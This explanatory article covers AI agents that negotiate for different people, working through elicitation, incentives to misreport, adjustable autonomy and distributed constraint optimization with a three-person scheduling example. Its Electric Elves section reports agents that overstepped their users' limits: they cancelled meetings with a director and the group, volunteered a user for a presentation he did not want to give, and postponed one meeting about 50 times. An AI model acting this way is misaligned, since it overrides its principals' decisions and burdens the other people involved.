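# AI Agents That Represent Different People: Coordinating Under Private and Changing Constraints

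## The setting: agents that act for different people

A personal AI agent is a program that does tasks for a person. It can read that person's mail and calendar, write messages, fill in forms and often make payments. Many tasks need someone else's consent. For example, a meeting needs a time that everyone can make, and a purchase needs a price that the seller will accept. When the other people have agents too, the agents must agree with each other, though each represents a different person and has information that the others lack.

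In economics and law, a principal is the person an agent acts for. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of how well language models bargain for a user, borrows the term from professions such as attorneys, real-estate agents and financial advisers, who owe their principals care, loyalty and confidentiality. A counterparty is another person who must agree to the outcome, or the agent acting for that person.

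A counterparty can be an opponent or a collaborator. In Microsoft's calendar tasks, the researchers gave the counterparty the inverse of the user's preferences, so the best slot for one side is the worst for the other. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheduling test with five agents, instead makes the task cooperative, with everyone trying to keep the disruption small. Most real meetings probably fall somewhere between the two, because people want the meeting to happen but disagree about when.

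Two kinds of private fact matter most. A veto is a hard constraint that rules out an option for everyone because one participant cannot or will not accept it. A cost is a number that measures how much an acceptable option burdens one participant. In CalBench, costs come from disturbing existing calendar entries. Moving an errand costs 1, 2 or 3 points, and moving a previously scheduled meeting costs 1 point for each calendar on which it has to move. Some entries are immovable, which makes them vetoes. Adding up costs across people assumes that everyone uses the same scale. A test designer can impose one, but among friends, a 4 from one person may mean less trouble than a 2 from another, and there is no way to tell from the numbers alone.

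In negotiation theory, the zone of possible agreement is the set of outcomes that every party could accept. If a buyer will pay at most $100 and the seller will take no less than $70, the zone runs from $70 to $100. For a meeting, it is the set of time slots that nobody rules out. Even skilled negotiators can't reach a deal if the zone is empty. When it contains several outcomes, the parties may disagree about which one to choose.

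### Whose agents they are

Two other arrangements look similar but are easier in important ways. One is a coding assistant that may split a job among a dozen subagents. The subagents message one another, but they all serve the same user. They can read the same files, none has a principal who gains by misleading the others, and the user can overrule them all. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, a commentary on consumer assistants, sets this case aside for the same reason and identifies your agent talking to your boss's agent as the new development.

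The other arrangement is one agent that serves several users. It has access to all of their information and no other agents to bargain with, but it must decide how to weigh the users' interests against each other and keep each user's private information from the others.

Agents that act for different people have no shared loyalty, and none of them can see everyone's information. Zou and colleagues point out that no party to a meeting can see all the calendars in full or has the authority to impose a time. In their test, each agent therefore sees and changes only its own calendar, and a meeting counts as scheduled only if every participant's agent has entered it in the same slot.

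### One meeting, three people

Ana, Ben and Chloe need to meet once, and there are four possible slots. Each has an agent that can see only the row for the person it represents.

| | Monday morning | Monday afternoon | Tuesday morning | Tuesday afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 2 | 5 | veto |
| Ben | veto | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | impossible | 7 | 9 | impossible |

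Suppose Ana has a flight on Tuesday afternoon and Ben has a hospital appointment on Monday morning, which he would rather not explain. Each vetoes the time they can't make, which leaves Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning as the zone of possible agreement. Monday afternoon is better for the group because its total cost is 7, compared with 9 for Tuesday morning. Ben still prefers Tuesday morning because his own cost is 1 instead of 4. Their agents have partial knowledge and look for the joint choice with the lowest total cost. Computer scientists call this a distributed constraint optimization problem.

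In the simplest procedure, one agent proposes the slot its principal most prefers, then the next best, and the others accept anything their principals have not vetoed. If Ana's agent goes first, Ben's agent rejects Monday morning and everyone accepts Monday afternoon. If Ben's agent goes first, Ana's agent rejects Tuesday afternoon and everyone accepts Tuesday morning. The result depends on who goes first. In the second case, the group does worse than it could have, but no agent can tell because none of them sees the whole table. Ana's agent knows that she would have preferred Monday afternoon by 3 points, but not whether that slot would have been worse for Ben by 1 point or 10, or whether he could have come at all.

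The agents can find the better slot by talking more, but every answer reveals some information. When Ana's agent opens, the others learn her two favorite slots in order and that Ben cannot do Monday morning. Even the result alone reveals something. Chloe's cost is 1 in both Monday slots, so if she hears only that Monday afternoon had the lowest total, she can work out that Monday morning was no better for Ana and Ben combined.

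An agent with access to someone's mail and accounts has far more information than any one question requires. In Hylak's example, a roommate's agent should be able to find out whether he recently bought dish soap, but not to ask for the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought. Both answers are in the same order history, so a permission that covers the whole history can't allow one question and block the other. But Zou and colleagues found that agents that kept quiet could deprive others of the cost information they needed to share the burden fairly. In the exchange that Ben's agent opened, Ana's 5 was information the group needed.

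Ben also has a reason to exaggerate. If the group picks the lowest total and he reports his true costs, he gets Monday afternoon. If he reports a cost of 7 for Monday afternoon, its total rises to 10 and the meeting moves to Tuesday morning. He saves 3 points, Ana loses 3 and Chloe loses 2. Any figure above 6 would move the meeting, and so would a false veto, which doesn't require him to guess the others' costs. Nobody can check his claim, since the only evidence of how much Monday afternoon bothers him is what he or his agent reports. If Ana reasons the same way and vetoes Tuesday morning, the zone of possible agreement looks empty, and the three don't meet even though they could have. Ben might hold back because he will have to deal with Ana and Chloe again. Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that their tasks leave this out, treating each negotiation as a separate encounter with no reputation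 to lose.

Any entry in the table may change, before or after the agents have agreed. If Chloe's cost for Monday afternoon rises from 1 to 4, the total for that slot becomes 10 and Tuesday morning is better, but only by one point, which may not justify moving everyone. Changes can also create better options. If the airline cancels Ana's flight and her cost for Tuesday afternoon falls to 1, the total for that slot is 3, far below any previous total. Because Monday afternoon already works for Ana, her agent might never mention the cancellation.

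New meetings also change the constraints. In CalBench, meetings arrive one after another, and each one agreed on becomes a commitment that may have to be moved to fit a later meeting. This sometimes requires asking people who have no part in the new meeting to reschedule.

### What a trusted planner would settle

The obvious remedy is to send all three rows to one planner that everyone trusts. The planner adds up the columns and picks Monday afternoon, regardless of who asked first. This solves the problem of the hidden table, and Zou and colleagues use such a planner as their benchmark. A solver with access to every calendar computes the lowest-cost schedule, and they measure how much higher the cost is when the agents reach their own agreement. One of the conventional scheduling protocols they compare is similar. Every agent sends its full list of costs to the agent that called the meeting,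 which picks the minimum. They class this protocol as low in cost and high in disclosure.

The planner's advantage does not extend to disclosure. Ana and Chloe may learn less about Ben than they would from open negotiation, but the planner now has his unavailable times, along with those of everyone else who uses it. All of them depend on the operator's discretion and the planner's security. Chloe can still draw her conclusion about Monday morning from the announced slot.

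The planner also cannot verify Ben's 4. It adds up the numbers it receives, so a reported 7 still moves the meeting to Tuesday. A known, fixed rule may even make the exaggeration easier to plan. The planner's table can also become outdated. If Ana's flight is canceled, the planner keeps recommending Monday afternoon until her agent sends a new row, which discloses more information and gives the agent another chance to misreport her preferences.

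A trusted planner is in effect a single agent with several users, and people often have good reasons not to want one. Ana and Ben may work for different companies, or Ana's calendar may contain other people's secrets as well as her own.

### From calendar programs to language-model assistants

The idea of a software assistant for each person is much older than language models. *Your agent, whose interests?* (Azhar, 2026) quotes a 1994 description by Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, of a "personal assistant" that learns from its user and from agents assisting other users. One of her group's prototypes scheduled meetings. In Maes's description, other people's agents are sources to learn from, not yet representatives of people with different wishes.

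Research on scheduling between agents dealt directly with the conflicting wishes, and Zou and colleagues trace their own test back to it. In 2004, Maheswaran and colleagues described scheduling many events across many private calendars as a distributed constraint problem, and Modi and Veloso studied how a later, more important meeting could displace an earlier one. By 2006, researchers were measuring how much private information such negotiations leak. In 2021, Farhadi and Jennings offered a protocol that lets users adjust the trade-off between privacy and cost.

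Agents of this kind exchange messages with a fixed form and a known meaning, such as a proposal, a refusal, or a list of costs. This makes their behavior comparatively easy to analyze, but it also requires someone to express each person's constraints and preferences as numbers before the agents can start.

An agent built on a language model can in principle take any statement or request as input, such as "not before ten unless it's the bank." In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues contrast such agents with older recommendation systems, which accept only the kind of input their designers planned for. They expect people to adopt AI agents for the reasons they hire human ones: the agent's time is cheaper, it does the task better, or the principal would rather not appear in person. Using ordinary language has a drawback when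 two such agents deal with each other. Unlike a refusal in a fixed format, a refusal in ordinary language can also contain the reason for it, a hint about the next offer, a bluff, or an instruction aimed at the other agent.

Assistants of this sort had reached ordinary consumers by September 2026. That month Meta launched Muse (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*), which according to Azhar soon became the top free iPhone app in the United States. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) gives ordering groceries and calling customer service as typical jobs. In such jobs the agent deals with a business, often through a person on the telephone who has no agent. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design these systems so that people learn at the start that they are dealing with an AI, unless this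 is obvious (Constantin, 2026, *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*). The requirement applies whether or not the person called is the provider's customer.

Direct contact between the agents of different people is newer, and the evidence for it is thin. The clearest case is Instinct, an assistant that was still in early access when its maker raised $1 billion at the end of September 2026. Dotson (2026), in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, reports that it can coordinate plans and exchange files with the Instinct assistants of a user's trusted friends and coworkers. Constantin reports the same feature. Both agents are copies of one company's product, which puts that company in something like the position of the trusted planner. The evidence of actual use is mainly anecdotal. Hylak reproduces two posts from September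 2026. One user had his Instinct ask his sister's Instinct for her Netflix code. Another told hers to contact her boyfriend's Instinct to plan a surprise, and then posted what his Instinct had texted him.

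## How an agent learns what its principal wants and when it should ask

Ana knows that she flies on Tuesday afternoon, that she hates packing in a hurry, and that she would put up with a fair amount to see Ben and Chloe. She has never written down that a meeting that morning would cost her 5 points. Her agent has to turn what she knows into a row of costs and vetoes, and then turn that row into a rule for answering proposals. Finding out a principal's preferences by asking, observing or inferring is called elicitation.

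Direct questions work best for vetoes, since people can usually list the appointments they can't move. But people also say "I can't do Tuesday morning" about times they merely dislike. The agent can find out which Ana means by asking whether she would still come if Tuesday morning were the only time left. If she would, Tuesday morning is a time she dislikes rather than a veto.

The agent can partly infer from Ana's calendar history how inconvenient different meeting times are for her. If she accepts eight o'clock meetings with clients but declines them with colleagues, early starts are probably inconvenient for her, but worth it for clients. An empty slot is harder to interpret, because Ana may keep Tuesday mornings free or nobody may have asked for one. The history also shows which times she prefers more readily than how strongly she prefers them. When she picks Monday over Tuesday, the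 agent learns that Tuesday is more inconvenient for her, but not whether the difference is 1 point or 10.

The agent now has an estimate for each slot and some idea of how wrong that estimate may be. A reasonable rule is to refuse vetoed slots, accept a slot if further negotiation is unlikely to produce a better one, hold out otherwise, and ask Ana when the decision depends on something the agent isn't sure of.

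### When a 5 becomes a veto

Ana's true row has a 5 for Tuesday morning and a veto for Tuesday afternoon. Here is what happens to the group's choice if her agent gets one entry wrong while Ben's and Chloe's rows stay the same.

| What Ana's agent records | Totals for the slots nobody vetoes | Slot with the lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| Her true row | Monday afternoon 7, Tuesday morning 9 | Monday afternoon |
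| Tuesday morning as a veto | Monday afternoon 7 | Monday afternoon |
| The flight as a cost of 4 | Monday afternoon 7, Tuesday morning 9, Tuesday afternoon 6 | Tuesday afternoon |

The mistaken veto cuts the zone of possible agreement from two slots to one, and nobody notices because the group was going to choose Monday afternoon anyway. If Chloe's Monday afternoon then fills up, the agents conclude that no time works, although Tuesday morning would still suit all three. Ben and Chloe can't detect the error because a mistaken veto looks the same as a real one. The veto can also leave the group with a worse slot even when the zone isn't empty. If Ben's inconvenience score for Monday afternoon rises from 4 to 8, the group's total for that slot becomes 11, and the agents stay with it although Tuesday morning totals 9.

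The opposite mistake, recording a veto as a dislike, puts the meeting at a time when Ana is at the airport. That is worse for her on the day, but she will find out and correct her agent. She never hears about the meetings that a mistaken veto prevents, so an agent that records every strong dislike as a veto to be safe can keep doing so for years.

### Learning from choices and from descriptions

An agent can learn how strong its principal's preferences are by offering trade-offs. In the 2000s, Pauline Berry, Melinda Gervasio and colleagues at SRI International, a research institute in California, built a calendar assistant called PTIME as part of a large office-assistant project funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency. PTIME started from general preferences that the user stated, such as favorite times of day. When a request came in, it offered several candidate schedules, and a learning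 algorithm adjusted the weights in its model of the user based on the user's pick. One candidate might keep a favorite hour but move an existing meeting, while another might leave the calendar alone but use a worse hour. Each pick was therefore evidence of how much the user valued one consideration relative to another. The drawbacks are that the user has to look at the candidates and that PTIME could learn only about the considerations its designers had built in.

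A language model can start learning what a person wants from a paragraph of ordinary prose. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, asked 781 online workers to describe the paid research tasks they liked and disliked, as if advising a friend who would choose for them. The workers then ranked 50 such tasks. A model read each description and gave every task a utility, a number for how much that person would value it. It derived the utilities from imagined lotteries, using a method that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The method measures how much people want something by the gambles they would accept in its place. The resulting utilities rank the tasks and also measure how strongly a person prefers one to another, which Ana's agent needs to know to tell a 2 from a 5.

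A person's description of their preferences also applies to options that did not exist when they wrote it. In an example from Rusak and colleagues, someone who says they love crisp, tart fruit and avoid pits has in effect given a rule for ranking any fruit, including fruit added later. An assistant could similarly use a description of someone's meeting preferences to handle a new kind of meeting.

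Checking the model's numbers was hard because the workers' own rankings were poor. Most people sorted their favorites and left the rest in the random starting order. One spent about six minutes on the 50 tasks and made five moves. MBA students did much the same when ranking 31 projects, although they had days to decide and the work would occupy them for a semester. The model's ranking agreed more closely with the rankings of participants who put in more effort, which suggests that careless ranking caused some of the disagreement.

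So the researchers brought 704 of the workers back two days later and asked them something easier, which was to choose between up to three tasks. Each task came from a different allocation procedure, though the workers weren't told this. One procedure used the model's utilities. Another, random serial dictatorship, let people take turns in random order and gave each the best remaining task on their own ranked list. In the third, each person had applied for a single task and risked losing it to someone else. When few people wanted the same tasks, participants tended to prefer the result of the single application. Under heavy competition, they tended to prefer the task from either of the other two procedures. This is decent evidence that a paragraph can convey usable preferences, but it doesn't isolate the paragraph's contribution, because the procedures differed in how they allocated tasks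 as well as in the data they used.

### Five minutes about books

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six of the AI company's offices. Each employee brought a book to give away and chatted for about five minutes with the company's model, Claude, about what they like to read. An agent running on Claude then used what it had learned to pitch books and negotiate trades with the other employees' agents. The employees also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare each person's ranking with the one their agent would have given.

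The two rankings of the ten books agreed on 61% of the 45 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is a score of 0.22 on the usual scale for comparing rankings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Anthropic calls the result "surprisingly good for such a short conversation," and perhaps it is, but an agent that is wrong about four pairs in ten doesn't know its principal well.

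The measure counts every pair equally, although confusing a person's first choice with the last does more harm than swapping the ninth and tenth. It also assumes that the person's ranking reflects their true preferences. If the participants behaved like the workers and students in Rusak's experiment, who ordered their five favorites and left the other five in random order, even an agent with perfect knowledge of their preferences would match only about 89% of pairs on average.

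Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. In the original market, however, the agents traded well, and the results fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals. Better bargaining can't fix that, because an agent that wrongly believes its principal likes thrillers will use its skill to get a thriller. In Anthropic's earlier office market, *Project Deal* (2026), agents could not check back with anyone, and one bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

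### Whether to be honest with one's own agent

A longer interview helps only if the principal answers honestly, and a principal can sometimes gain by misleading her own agent. Suppose Ana's agent immediately accepts any slot that she rates at 5 points of inconvenience or less. Ben's agent proposes Tuesday afternoon, which Ana's agent refuses, and then Tuesday morning. If Ana has told her agent the truth, it accepts Tuesday morning, which she rates at 5. If she has said that Tuesday morning is impossible, her agent refuses it and the meeting goes to Ben's next proposal, Monday afternoon, which she rates at 2, so the lie saves her 3 points.

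Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves a general result about such cases. Let π be the agent's rule, so that π(t) is the action it takes when the principal reports preferences t. The reachable actions are all those that some report would produce. Write θ for the principal's true preferences and U(a) for the payoff that she expects, given θ, if her agent takes action a while everyone else's agents behave as usual. The agent's within-range regret is

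W = (highest U(a) among the reachable actions a) − U(π(θ)).

W measures how far the action that follows an honest report falls short of the best action that any report could have produced. The theorem is that W equals the most the principal can gain by misreporting to her own agent. She can influence the action only through her report, so choosing a report amounts to choosing one of the reachable actions. Her best report therefore gets her the highest payoff among those actions, and W is that payoff minus what honesty would have given her. Honest reporting is optimal exactly when W is zero. In Ana's case the agent could have refused Tuesday morning, so W is 3.

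Dube calls an agent loyal if it always picks, from the actions it can produce, the one that best serves the preferences its principal reports. With a loyal agent, W is zero, and the principal can tell the truth. A loyal agent that knew Ana's true costs and expected Monday afternoon to come next would turn down Tuesday morning on its own. Loyalty in this sense has nothing to do with candor toward Ben, and a low W doesn't make an agent good. An agent that accepts every proposal has a W of zero because Ana's reports don't change what it does.

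Limits on what an agent may do can also leave an honest principal worse off than a dishonest one. Suppose an item is worth $200 to a buyer in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The only rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $300. A bid of b then yields an average profit of (200 − b) × b/300, which peaks at $33.33 when b = 100. One of Dube's examples is a prudence rule that caps bids at 40% of the value the buyer reports. Under that rule, the agent of an honest buyer bids $80, for an average profit of $32. If the buyer instead claims a value of $250, the agent can bid $100 and earn the full $33.33, so W is $1.33.

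The rule has prevented nothing here, and the buyer has learned from it to exaggerate. Dube shows that this problem arises whenever there is a single best reachable action and a restriction moves the honest report away from it but leaves another report that still leads to it. The person then gets a better result by misreporting. An agent that chooses the best action within the permitted range avoids this, but some actions then become unreachable whatever the person reports. If a filter instead changes the agent's choice afterward, people have a reason to rephrase their reports.

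To test the prediction, Dube had 25 language models from five providers bid for a client, then shrank every bid above 40 by a fixed formula. With all 25, the client could have gained by overstating the value. For 17 of them, which bid identically, the best overstatement averaged 1.76 times the true value. Because Dube imposed the reduction and the models never saw it, the result confirms the arithmetic more than it shows how loyal any assistant on the market is. The client must also work out which overstatement would help, which is easy in a simple auction but may not be in a conversation.

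The result makes elicitation harder. If Ana notices that her agent concedes too easily, she will start to describe dislikes as vetoes, and the agent's understanding of what she wants will get worse the longer she uses it.

### What a question costs and what it saves

Every question takes some of the principal's attention, so an agent should ask only when the expected loss from guessing is larger than the loss from interrupting. Suppose Monday afternoon has fallen through and Tuesday morning is the last slot. Ana's agent thinks there is a 30% chance that she would veto it. If she wouldn't, the meeting is worth 10 points to her and the inconvenient time takes away 5, so attending leaves her 5 points better off. If she would, agreeing and then having to cancel would lose her 20 points. Accepting without asking therefore has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20, or 6 points, and refusing without asking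 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 5, or 3.5 points. Refusing is the better guess, and a question that settles the matter saves 3.5 points, so the agent should ask if interrupting Ana loses her less than that.

By the same calculation, the question had no value while Monday afternoon was still open and better, because the agent would have chosen that slot whatever Ana answered. This is a reason to ask late, although by then Ana may be on her plane and unable to answer. Answers also become less reliable with age. If Ana said in March that Tuesdays were fine, her agent should trust that less by September, and much less if a flight confirmation arrives in her mail. The agent should ask again once the expected loss from relying on the old answer exceeds the burden of asking.

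Even people who work with agents all day have little attention to spare for them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for human input made up 80% of elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic. Anthropic economists Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The 80% figure measures delay rather than annoyance, since an agent can wait through someone's lunch hour without bothering anyone. But when agents represent different people, the delay is itself a problem because it keeps Ben and Chloe waiting too.

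### Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California faced this problem with real meetings more than two decades earlier. Their system, Electric Elves, ran around the clock in their own institute for about seven months from June 2000 and gave each user an agent named Friday. If a user seemed likely to be late for a meeting, Friday could ask what to do, tell the others, postpone the meeting or cancel it. It could also volunteer its user to present at the weekly research meeting. Friday varied how much it decided by itself, which the designers called adjustable autonomy.

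In the first version, Friday learned from examples of its user's decisions when to act alone and when to ask. If it asked and the user did not reply in time, it acted anyway. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe, 2002) describes the results. One agent canceled a meeting with the division's director because it had generalized too far from a few examples. Another canceled the group's weekly research meeting when its user failed to answer in time. A third volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. One postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It had learned its rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the other people who were waiting.

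The designers concluded that their original approach was too rigid. Friday made a single choice between deciding by itself and handing the decision to the user, and it ignored the inconvenience to the rest of the group. The new version planned a sequence of actions. It might ask the user, postpone the meeting a little if no answer came, keep waiting, and finally decide by itself. The designers chose the sequence using a Markov decision process, a method for finding the best action in each situation when the consequences are uncertain. The calculation included the chance that the user would reply, the value of having the user decide instead of Friday, and the inconvenience that waiting and postponing caused everyone else.

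A simplified example shows how this determines when Friday should stop waiting. If the chance of a reply is 2% per minute, and the user's decision would on average be 10 points better than Friday's, then another minute of waiting is worth 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 points. Early in the day, the delay barely affects the others, so Friday should wait. Once people start walking to the meeting room, an extra minute may leave them 0.5 points worse off, which is more than the 0.2 points gained by waiting, so Friday should already have acted. A postponement gives the user more time to reply, but it burdens the group each time, so the losses from 50 small delays add up.

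The researchers also let users forbid particular actions, such as canceling on the director, even if the calculation favored them. They reported that the new agents did not repeat the earlier mistakes. However, the users were a small group of colleagues who had built the system and could forgive an agent more readily than a division director might.

### Advisor, coach or delegate

An agent can also leave every decision to its principal and only give advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared giving advice with acting for the player in an experiment with 243 people in 81 groups of three. Participants traded colored chips that had a different private value for each player, and tried to increase the total value of their own chips. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help, in random order. An Advisor recommended a move that the player could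 accept or change. A Coach commented on the move that the player had planned. A Delegate made the move itself, and a player who chose to use it could not stop that move. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could choose to play without help on any turn.

When asked which kind they would use again, 44% of participants chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none of them. But groups traded best with access to a Delegate. Earlier groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the largest total gain possible. Groups with a Delegate available did 8.4 percentage points better, compared with 2.6 points for a Coach and 0.6 for an Advisor. In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues call the Delegate gain significant, but its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 when they correct for making three comparisons, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The groups without AI also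 came from a previous experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call a human filter, meaning that players often changed or ignored the Advisor's suggestions and went back to cautious, even-looking swaps. Accepted offers made with the Advisor's help created more joint gain than accepted offers players made by hand (3.20 against 2.68). Time pressure may also have contributed, because players had 60 seconds to make a proposal and the model took more than 10 of them, leaving less time to consider its advice. The Delegate acted without needing the player to consider advice.

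Agents in the experiment also didn't have to work out what their principals wanted, the difficulty that held back Project Swap, because the researchers assigned each chip a value. Players who overrode the model were therefore usually changing choices that weren't wrong. If they overrode an agent that misjudges four in ten pairs of books, they would correct real mistakes. The 44% who preferred to keep control may have been following a rule that is sensible in ordinary life but didn't help in this game.

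As one compromise, Zhu and colleagues suggest delegation with a veto window, in which the agent acts unless its principal objects in time. Ana's agent would tell her that it is about to accept Tuesday morning and give her ten minutes to stop it. She would have less to do than if she had to answer a question, but the agent would be treating her silence as consent, as the Friday agent did when it canceled the weekly research meeting.

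## Distributed constraint optimization: the model and its algorithms

Once Ana's agent has a usable row of costs and vetoes, it has to combine that row with Ben's and Chloe's, but no agent holds the whole table. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1990s, mostly for teams of sensors or office assistants. Their algorithms for distributed constraint optimization problems (DCOPs) differ in how many messages they need, how large those messages are, and which agents see whose costs.

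### The formal model

Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, a survey of the field, define a DCOP as a tuple ⟨A, X, D, F, α⟩:

- A is a finite set of agents.
- X is a finite set of variables, the open decisions.
- D gives each variable a finite domain, the values it can take.
- F is a set of cost functions. Each one covers some of the variables and gives every combination of their values a cost, which is zero, a positive number or infinity.
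- α assigns each variable to the agent that controls it.

An assignment σ picks one value for every variable. The agents want the assignment with the lowest total cost:

σ* = argmin over σ of Σ f(σ), summed over all cost functions f in F.

An infinite cost represents a veto. Any number plus infinity is infinity, so one infinite cost rules out an assignment no matter how well it suits everyone else.

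An older model, the distributed constraint satisfaction problem, has only allowed and forbidden combinations, equivalent to costs of 0 and infinity. In that model, Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning are equally good for Ana, Ben and Chloe because nobody rules out either. The model also can't be used to choose between options that all break some constraint. To handle such cases, Hirayama and Yokoo (1997), in *Distributed Partial Constraint Satisfaction Problem*, minimized the largest number of broken constraints for any one agent. They didn't minimize the total because the lowest total may put the whole burden on one agent. For the three friends, both rules lead to Monday afternoon, where the largest individual cost is 4, against 5 on Tuesday morning.

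In the standard setup, an agent knows only the cost functions that involve its own variables. It exchanges messages only with its neighbors, the agents that share a cost function with it. Finding the best assignment is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the problem's size.

### Turning meetings into variables

A single variable could represent the time of Ana, Ben and Chloe's meeting, but only one agent controls each variable, and that agent would need to know how inconvenient every slot is for the other two people. Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2004) compared this encoding with two alternatives in *Taking DCOP to the Real World*, while working on software assistants for office staff.

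In this framework, person n assigns meeting k a value V(n,k) for each slot it occupies, and assigns each slot t a value F(n,t) for staying free. The best schedule maximizes the sum of V(n,k) − F(n,t) over all meetings, participants and occupied slots, with nobody in two meetings at once. An unscheduled meeting adds zero, so the best schedule leaves out any meeting whose total value to its participants is less than the value of the free time it would use. Reversing the signs turns this into an equivalent cost-minimization problem.

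Maheswaran and colleagues write that a person can rule out a slot by valuing the free time above any meeting. This isn't quite a veto, because the others' gains can still outweigh that person's loss. Suppose Ana has a flight on Tuesday afternoon and values keeping the slot free at 11 and the meeting at 10, while Ben and Chloe would each gain 5 from meeting then. The total gain is 9, so if no other slot does better, the agents schedule the meeting during Ana's flight. To prevent this, her value for the free slot has to exceed her value for the meeting plus everything the others could gain, which is 20 here.

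The three encodings use different variables, so they require agents to disclose different information. The last column gives the number of cycles that ADOPT, a search algorithm described below, needed for two agents to schedule two meetings in an eight-slot calendar. A cycle is one round in which every agent reads its messages, computes and replies.

| Encoding | Variables | What it exposes | Cycles |
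|---|---|---|---|
| Events as variables | One start time per meeting, controlled by one participant's agent | That agent needs every participant's values and authority over their time | 14 |
| Private events as variables | Each participant's own copy of each start time | Each agent starts with only its principal's values, and others see the proposed times and any costs the algorithm passes on | 97 |
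| Time slots as variables | Every slot in each person's calendar, holding a meeting or nothing | An agent that announces its variables shows neighbors which meeting fills which slot | 8,450 |

When each participant has a private copy of a meeting's start time, equality constraints require the copies to match. If two copies differ, the schedule incurs a penalty M, which must be larger than the number of people times the number of slots times the highest value anyone puts on a meeting. No schedule can gain that much, so the copies always match in the best schedule. If the highest value is private, the agents use a ceiling that the system sets for everyone.

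For the three friends, this gives three variables with four possible values each. Ana's row is the cost function on her copy, and an infinite cost applies whenever two copies differ. Private copies are the natural choice for agents with different principals because no agent has to hand over its calendar before the work starts. They are slower, though, and on larger meeting problems Maheswaran and colleagues found that they took about ten times as many cycles as one variable per meeting. Private copies protect Ana's row only at the start, and what happens to it afterward depends on the algorithm.

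### DPOP on the three-person meeting

Petcu and Faltings introduced DPOP, the distributed pseudotree optimization procedure, in *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*. The agents arrange the variables in a pseudotree, a tree in which any two variables that share a cost function lie on the same branch. They then send costs up from the leaves to the root and decisions back down.

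If Ana's copy equals Ben's and Ben's equals Chloe's, all three are equal, so a chain of two links is enough. In this example, Ana is at the bottom of the chain and Chloe is at the top, and the slots run in order from Monday morning to Tuesday afternoon.

1. Ana's agent sends Ben's agent (0, 2, 5, ∞), her cost for each slot that Ben might choose.
2. Ben's agent adds his row, (∞, 4, 1, 0), and sends Chloe's agent (∞, 6, 6, ∞).
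3. Chloe's agent adds her row, (1, 1, 3, 2), gets (∞, 7, 9, ∞) and announces Monday afternoon to Ben's agent.
4. Ben's agent enters Monday afternoon and passes the decision on to Ana's agent.

Four messages are enough to find the slot that the trusted planner would have chosen, whatever order the agents stand in.

But Ben's agent has now read Ana's entire row, including her veto. Chloe's agent knows that Ana and Ben's combined cost is 6 in either open slot, but not how it is split between them or which of them ruled out Tuesday afternoon. Ana's agent learns only the result. Ben can also infer that Monday afternoon costs Chloe no more than Tuesday morning, because it was chosen when his and Ana's combined cost was the same for both.

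Hirayama and Yokoo rejected sending everything to one central solver, although they conceded it might be more efficient. They asked "who on earth wants to expose an individual's schedule". DPOP has no central solver, but it still sends Ana's full schedule to Ben.

### Why DPOP's messages grow

Ana's message had only four numbers because her cost depended on just one choice outside her control. Suppose the friends instead need three separate meetings, Ana with Ben, Ben with Chloe, and Chloe with Ana, and each meeting is one variable. Any two of the meetings share a person, so no two can take the same slot. The best time for Ana and Ben's meeting depends on the times of the other two, so a message about it needs a cost for every combination of those times, which makes 4 × 4, or 16, numbers. If their meeting could conflict with five others still to be scheduled, the message would need 4⁵, or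 1,024, numbers.

The largest DPOP message has dʷ entries, where d is the number of values per variable and w is the induced width of the pseudotree. The induced width is the largest number of higher variables that the costs of any one branch depend on. It is 1 for a problem that is already a tree and 2 for a ring of any length. The number of messages grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. A better pseudotree can reduce the width, but finding the best one is NP-hard. Petcu and Faltings build theirs with a simple depth-first walk through the graph, which usually gives a width reasonably close to the minimum.

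The DPOP experiments simulated organizations with a hierarchy of departments, using private copies and eight possible slots per meeting. With 30 agents and 14 meetings, the largest message had 512 (8³) entries. With 200 agents and 101 meetings, it had about 262,000 (8⁶) entries, and the agents needed 610 messages and 96 cycles. The width therefore only doubled, from 3 to 6, while the number of agents grew almost sevenfold.

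This is due in large part to the hierarchy, in which most people meet only their own department. The largest messages probably never crossed the network, since a single agent handles all of one person's meetings, and those conflict mainly with each other. If everybody in a company or a group of friends met everybody else, the width could easily reach 10, and the largest message would then have more than a billion entries. Agents can send such a message in pieces, or they can send upper and lower bounds instead of exact costs and give up the guarantee of an optimal schedule.

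### Searching with small messages

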